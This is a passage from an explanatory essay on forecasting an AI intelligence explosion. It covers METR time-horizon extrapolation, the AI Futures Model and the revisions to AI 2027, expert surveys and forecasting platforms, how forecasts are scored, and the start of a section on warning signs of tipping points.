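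In the same example, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants to be 95 per cent sure of finishing in time must begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. The example starts at full automation, when doublings take 4.5 months, so a government that waited until then would be too late to be that sure.

The paper also considers an observer who knows only that *r* probably lies between 0.73 and 2.09, the range for computer vision. Under one reasonable probability distribution for *r*, there is a 74 per cent chance that *r* is above 1 and an explosion follows. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The expected wait, the average over all the possible values of *r* above 1, is infinite.

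An *r* barely above 1 means an extremely slow explosion. In the smooth version of the model, the wait is about 17 months if *r* is 1.39, more than five years if it is 1.1, and more than fifty years if it is 1.01. Halving the gap between *r* and 1 doubles the wait but roughly halves the chance that *r* lies so close to 1, so each halving adds about the same amount to the average wait. Because the gap can be halved indefinitely, the average is infinite. A forecaster in this position could reasonably give a median date but not an average one.

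These figures illustrate how the model behaves, and the paper states that they are not forecasts. The model leaves out limits on computing and data, and the size of an improvement in it does not correspond to anything measured in real research. The waits also begin at full automation, so a forecaster who wants calendar dates has to estimate when AI will be able to do all of AI research. The AI Futures Model attempts this by extrapolating capability trends.

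## Extrapolating AI capabilities to a date

Several forecasts, including the AI Futures Model, extend the trend in a measure of what AI systems can do to work out when it will reach a chosen level. The AI Futures Model started from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Tadepalli also used this measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports two time horizons for each system, the task lengths at which it is predicted to succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system takes.

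Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how the horizons are calculated. METR ran each system about eight times on each task, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A system with even odds on 16-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 on 8-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on 4-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is only 4 hours.

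The length of tasks that the best AI systems can finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and the pace has since picked up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

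### From a trend to a date

Extrapolating the trend to a date requires three numbers: the current horizon, the horizon AI would need for the milestone, and the doubling time.

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the best system has a horizon of 16 hours and the milestone requires one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, which is about 7 doublings. This takes 28 months if each doubling takes 4 months, and 38 months if each takes 5.5. Requiring three working years adds about 1.6 doublings. The table gives the wait in months for several combinations.

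| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| One working year | 28 | 38 | 49 |
| Three working years | 34 | 47 | 60 |
| A hundred working years | 54 | 75 | 95 |

METR's data provide the current horizon and the doubling time, but the required horizon is a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, asked whether an 80 per cent horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of a hundred years. In the table, the wait is just over a year for the first value and almost eight years for the second. A mistake about the current horizon matters much less, since doubling it brings the date forward by only one doubling time.

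Earlier forecasters had the same problem and used the human brain to set the threshold. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model also started from the brain and gave 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

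Forecasts of the horizon itself need no threshold, so they are easier to check. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, a new system reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. By November, the best systems had reached a horizon of a working week, which is the top of her range if that week is 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then. At the recent pace, her central forecast was about four months late, a small error compared with the years between the rows of the table.

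### Running out of tasks

METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The 12-hour figure that surprised Cotra had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. The November update includes longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

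Longer tasks cost more to build, and it costs more to pay people to attempt them. In 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell, when it mattered most, whether horizons were still growing exponentially or were growing faster than that, towards infinity.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for guesses in the human completion times and for failed attempts by people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

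Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems passed that easy stretch some time ago and their horizons have kept doubling quickly, so it can't explain the recent pace, but it makes a straight line drawn through the whole record less trustworthy.

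A larger worry is that METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, while much of research depends on judgement. Faisal describes how METR recently asked AI systems to design evaluations that its own researchers could use. Staff judged none of the results good enough, though the best system came close, and a year earlier every system had fallen clearly short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

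In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, he put the horizon on real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay a forecast by 20 months if it stayed constant. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly. His comparison is rough, because he inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI capabilities and because some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible. But it is a good reason not to treat a one-year horizon on METR's tasks as the ability to do a year of somebody's job.

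### The AI Futures Model

The simple formula assumes a constant doubling time. In the AI Futures Model, progress instead depends on effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. The trend can slow if companies can't keep adding chips and staff as quickly, and speed up as AI does more of the research. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values and tracks five milestones.

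| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all the company's human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
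| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage of the model ends with the automated coder. In the second, AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, and the third covers how fast AI then improves itself. In the 2025 version, the simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalled until companies added more computing power. If only research taste improved, successive doublings of AI's contribution to research got faster in 38 per cent of simulations. With median parameters, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last.

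The forecast dates depend heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. The forecasters preferred a super-exponential curve because they expected AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. (As Ord warned, an infinite horizon need not mean unlimited ability.) When Kokotajlo switched to an ordinary exponential and kept his other parameters, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. The data available in 2025 were not enough to tell which curve was right.

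Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold. They preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

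The threshold matters less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. But the date now depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound on today's value, and starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays the date by almost two years.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is some reassurance, but the three estimates are not really independent, because he chose the uncertain parameters for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledged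 that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved

The project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes the arrival of superhuman AI in detail. The year in the title was the group's mode, the single most likely year, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. People often took it for the group's central estimate, but the forecasters' medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case.

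The table keeps the different milestones and kinds of estimate apart. A superhuman coder is similar to an automated coder but somewhat more demanding.

| Published | Milestone | Kind of estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Group's mode | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's median | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo; Lifland | Late 2029; 2032 |
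| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo; Lifland | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's median | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely", according to all the authors | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65 per cent chance | Before 2028 |

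Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not be evidence against the forecasts.

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because the model had been rebuilt. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, the old version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old version had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Revised parameters added the last year, only partly because of new data on AI systems.

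*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the dates moved earlier in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new systems had improved quickly. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because the new Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These two changes shorten the wait in the worked example above from 47 months to 28, and his own median moved about a year and a half earlier.

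The biggest surprise came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was running at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November.

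They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering simulations is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but when fewer than one in 25 remain, the result depends on the unusual parameter values that produced them. The model may also have an error that filtering can't fix. Its builders looked for one but reached no firm conclusion.

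### Revisions and predictability

These swings show that a median forecast in this field holds for a few months at most. In August 2026 three people using the same model had medians that spanned 26 months, and their 90th percentiles ranged from 2030 to 2070. Lifland's median moved about two years between December 2025 and August 2026, but on both dates he gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by about the middle of 2027. The early end of the range was steadier than the median, and it may be the more useful number for someone deciding when to start preparing.

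A forecast should change with new evidence, but an honest forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose she puts the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 at 30 per cent, and expects next quarter's news to move her estimate to either 50 or 20 per cent. If she thinks both equally likely, her average future estimate is 35 per cent, so she should say 35 now. An estimate of 30 makes sense only if she thinks the fall is twice as likely as the rise.

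Kokotajlo knowingly departed from this rule in December 2025. He wrote that private information was pushing him towards earlier dates and that he expected his next update to go the same way, which it did. If he already expected to move to an earlier date, his December forecast should have included part of that change.

An honest forecaster's median date can keep moving later. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, its median date is always between six and seven years away, so each year without the event moves the median back by a year. The small chance that the event happens early balances this delay, so the forecaster's expected date, averaged over both possibilities, does not change. Repeated postponement of a forecast is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own.

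A forecaster's probabilities should also move only a limited amount on average. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates correctly, the squares of the later changes should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average by the time the question is settled. Starting from 50 per cent, the expected total is 0.25, and six changes of 20 percentage points already add up to 0.24. A forecaster who made changes that large every quarter for years would be overreacting to the news. The project has made one major revision towards later dates and three towards earlier ones since *AI 2027*, which is too few to establish either bias or overreaction.

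### Scenarios as a method

*AI 2027* also tries to forecast the form of the transition. The scenario was written in order, starting with the period up to mid-2025, with each later period describing what would follow from the one before, until it reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the scenario was written again from the start. It draws on trends, expert feedback and war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. It has two endings, one in which the race to superintelligence continues and one in which it slows down.

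A date for an automated coder leaves out who would have one, how closely rivals would follow, and whether governments would have noticed. A scenario has to include these details, and working them out can expose gaps that a graph doesn't show. In *AI 2027*, unreliable AI assistants come first, then coding agents that transform programming, then AI that takes over research inside the leading company. Its two endings branch from roughly the same premises, which shows how two people could agree on the technology and the date and still expect very different worlds.

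A detailed scenario makes many small predictions about the years before the main event, so it can be checked before then. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with the scenario's and stretches the remaining timeline to match. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

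The 65 per cent figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. The measure closest to an intelligence explosion, how much AI speeds up software research, was furthest behind. A critic quoted in Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, pointed out that it stood at only 17 per cent of the prediction, and that the 65 per cent mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Someone replied there that the leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

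By November the project estimated that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Estimates of this speedup, the most important measure, had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, probably both because the speedup grew quickly and because the early estimates were poor. The average pace of the other measures had given little warning of this change.

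The scenario has been less accurate about politics. Its section on mid-2026, in which China brings its AI companies together and prioritizes computing power, was more of a miss by the project's own assessment. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap. It described Chinese systems as six months behind the leaders, and they were about seven months behind.

Adding detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 35 per cent chance. Choosing the most likely outcome at each step also tends to produce dates that are too early, because a step can take much longer than usual but not much less time. Suppose each of ten steps has a 50 per cent chance of taking 2 months, a 30 per cent chance of taking 4 and a 20 per cent chance of taking 10. A scenario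 that uses the most likely time for every step takes 20 months, but the average total is 42 months.

Stretching the timeline also assumes that the same factor applies throughout, which is doubtful for an intelligence explosion. The pace depends largely on money, chips and human researchers before full automation, and on how strongly AI improves AI afterwards. Nearly all the predictions that people have been able to grade so far concern the period before full automation, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the explosion in the second half of the story will happen as described.

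## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and their track record

The AI Futures Project gets its dates from a model, but three people choose many of the model's inputs. Other organisations ask many people for the date instead of using a model. Some survey AI researchers, who know the technology. Others recruit people with a good record of predicting world events, or run websites where anyone can post a probability.

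### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the largest round, held in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each person answered only some of the questions. 'High-level machine intelligence', meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was the subject of 1,714 estimates of when it would be feasible. For what the paper calls full automation of labour, 774 people estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which each milestone had an even chance of being reached, according to the combined forecast.

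| Survey | Participants | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast date for every job came between 69 and 104 years after the date for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They point out that people who got the occupation question had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be among the last would be. Having just thought about such a job, they may well have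 given a later date for all jobs.

A second change of wording moved the forecast date by 17 years. Half the participants were given probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated the year for each, while the other half were given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probabilities. The researchers also asked people how far their own field had progressed towards human level during their time in it, and extrapolated from the answers.

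| How the researchers asked in 2023 | Years to an even chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, with probabilities given | 17 |
| Extrapolation from progress in one's own field | 19 (median projection) |
| Every task, both versions combined | 24 |
| Every task, with years given | 34 |
| Every occupation | 93 |

Combining the answers also requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in merging the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. AI Impacts averages the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 was 10 per cent, which could mean that everyone thought it unlikely, or that a tenth of the participants were sure of it and the rest ruled it out.

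I would therefore put little weight on 2047 as a date.

The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen over the next year or so, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

### What researchers said about an intelligence explosion

Participants in the same surveys rated a version of Good's argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, meaning 41 to 60 per cent on the survey's scale.

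Participants also estimated what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median participant gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the chances were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. So the typical researcher expected a large acceleration eventually but doubted that it would come quickly. These medians were the same as in 2016, except that the 60 per cent had been 50. Over that period, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, but their views on what would follow hardly changed.

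METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a later pilot study on the speed of AI progress. In it, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments on world events, estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimates were 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI was already beating human researchers at month-long projects. These numbers are rough because only 18 people took part, but the question is good because it specifies how much acceleration would count.

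### Panels and platforms

The largest continuing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and the public roughly every month. Its second wave drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy institutes.

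The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

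The headline date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived, which has roughly an 80 per cent chance. The experts put half of the conditional probability before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065. The overall probability is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, and it reaches 50 per cent somewhere between the two. Respondents are also forecasting the panel's opinion, so somebody who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the other panellists will take ten years to admit it should answer 2045.

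An earlier LEAP question caused confusion in this way. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* repeated it as "23% odds". But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

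Metaculus, a website where members post and update probabilities, gives much earlier dates. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car from written instructions. *AGI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast was 2031 in February 2026, compared with 2060 in 2020.

Sentinel, a small team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, asked its members when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. Five forecasters gave medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The median of these is 2031 and the mean is about 2036, so in a group this small the choice between them moves the forecast by about five years. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel moved its date from 2031 to about 2028 in November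 2026.

| Who | When | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10 per cent chance by 2027 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half 2039–2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not stated |
| Metaculus members | February 2026 | First general AI system | 2031 | Lower quartile 2027 |
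| Sentinel | Before November 2026 | AI much better than anyone at every cognitive task | 2031 | Individual medians 2030–2050 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Not stated |

Differences in definition can explain only some of the disagreement, because Sentinel's event is the most demanding in the table yet has the earliest date. People who choose to forecast AI probably also differ from economists and policy researchers who join a panel by invitation.

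### Old predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. People in both 1970 and 2000 tended to think that AI was about twenty years off, a tendency Vinge's friend Charles Platt had already complained about.

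Armstrong and Sotala's other well-known finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, is still cited but came from a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the public database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. The cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

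Several people have graded Kurzweil's many dated predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of them himself and counted 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong later organised volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, and they found them about evenly split between right and wrong. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and judged more than half simply false.

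The score clearly depends on who grades the predictions. Counting hits is a more serious problem, because it ignores how hard each prediction was and how confident the forecaster felt. A prediction that comes true two years late also counts the same as one that never comes true.

### Calibration and scoring

Tournaments avoid this by asking for probabilities. Calibration is the first thing to check, but a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a person who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

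The Brier score rewards both calibration and information. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30 per cent every day is calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 80 per cent on 30 days, of which 24 are wet, and 9 per cent on the other 70, of which 6 are wet. The second is also calibrated but scores 0.10, because those forecasts give more information about which days will be wet.

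LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows how widely the score can differ between forecasters. In the late summer of 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81 per cent, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd (2026) reports that AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, so the first group scores 0.04 or better on this question and the second 0.49 or worse.

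### How recent forecasts have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate and other fields. The institute's first accuracy results, published in September 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. They had predicted scores on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the year in which AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad alone the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent, so the experts were closer, but their forecast was still poor.

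LEAP's short-range forecasts have followed the same pattern. The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's own reports, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and on Todd's review of recent forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | 14 per cent in 2026, 33 per cent by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33 per cent soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
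| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The first result in the table is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had 15 problems and the new system solved five. The last result is the largest miss, at 28 years. Todd, a LEAP panellist, did no better on that subject, giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

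The heads of AI companies did fairly well in Todd's review, which found that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checked five well-known predictions and counted one hit. The misses include the claim that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a late event as a miss, while Todd measured how late it was. Five predictions are too few to support much of a conclusion. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading.

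These misses are not separate pieces of evidence, because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the general pace of AI progress. A forecaster who misjudged that pace once, in 2025, would have missed on all of them.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A weather forecaster can check her 30 per cent forecasts against what happened on hundreds of days. It takes roughly a hundred comparable cases to tell whether a forecast of 5 per cent a year should be 10 per cent, and for the singularity there are none. Forecasters can borrow a base rate from something else, such as industrial revolutions or AI Impacts' list of technological jumps, but the estimate then depends largely on which comparison they choose.

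Skill at forecasting a year or two ahead may also differ from skill at forecasting decades ahead. People do well on short-range questions by extending trends sensibly and following the news, but extending trends would mislead them about a transition that breaks the trend. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence on this. The institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions settled by 2025 and their estimates of the long-run risks.

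Shared information is another problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many forecasters moving to earlier dates after METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. He agreed with the direction but thought many of them were making up for updates they should have made months before. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Many revised dates therefore now rest on one uncertain estimate.

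Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than it appears. If the errors of ten equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their answers gives an error variance only 18 per cent lower than a single forecaster's, so the ten provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

Incentives can bias a whole group's forecasts in the same direction. AI companies raise money from investors who believe in rapid progress, and academics may worry more about looking foolish than about predicting too late a date. Tournaments counter this by rewarding accuracy, but a reward for a correct forecast about 2100 would come too late to affect anyone's behaviour.

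### The case for scoring milestones anyway

Even so, near-term scores separate better forecasters from worse ones. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four of Metaculus's quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead was statistically significant in three. On a separate benchmark that adjusts for difficulty, Brier scores improved from 0.131 for GPT-4 to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released almost two years later. The gap between AI systems and people has since narrowed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy.

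Milestones leading up to a transition can also test the beliefs behind a long-range forecast. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 because AI is improving slowly should also expect slow progress in 2026, which can be checked within months. In a 2025 AI Digest survey, the median forecast for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. This is some evidence for their view of how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show whether progress at that pace will lead where they expect.

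A period of fast progress will also make anyone who always expects fast progress look accurate. The best protection is to include questions that enthusiasts would have got wrong when scoring forecasters. The same 2025 survey had one such question, on how much the public would care about AI, which its participants overestimated. Another is the effect on the economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who predicted both the 2026 progress in mathematics and the lack of a large effect on employment would deserve much more attention than one who predicted only the progress in mathematics.

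## Warning signs before abrupt change in other systems

Ecologists and climate scientists are better placed to predict abrupt change than singularity forecasters are, because lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents have changed abruptly before, and measurable warning signs preceded some of these changes. If similar signs preceded a technological transition, people might anticipate it even without a good model of how it works.

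### Critical slowing down

A fish population that loses a tenth of its members in a bad winter normally grows back. Overfishing weakens this recovery, and beyond some level of fishing the population collapses. That level is a tipping point, where a stable state disappears and the system moves to a different one. Before many tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks, an effect scientists call critical slowing down.

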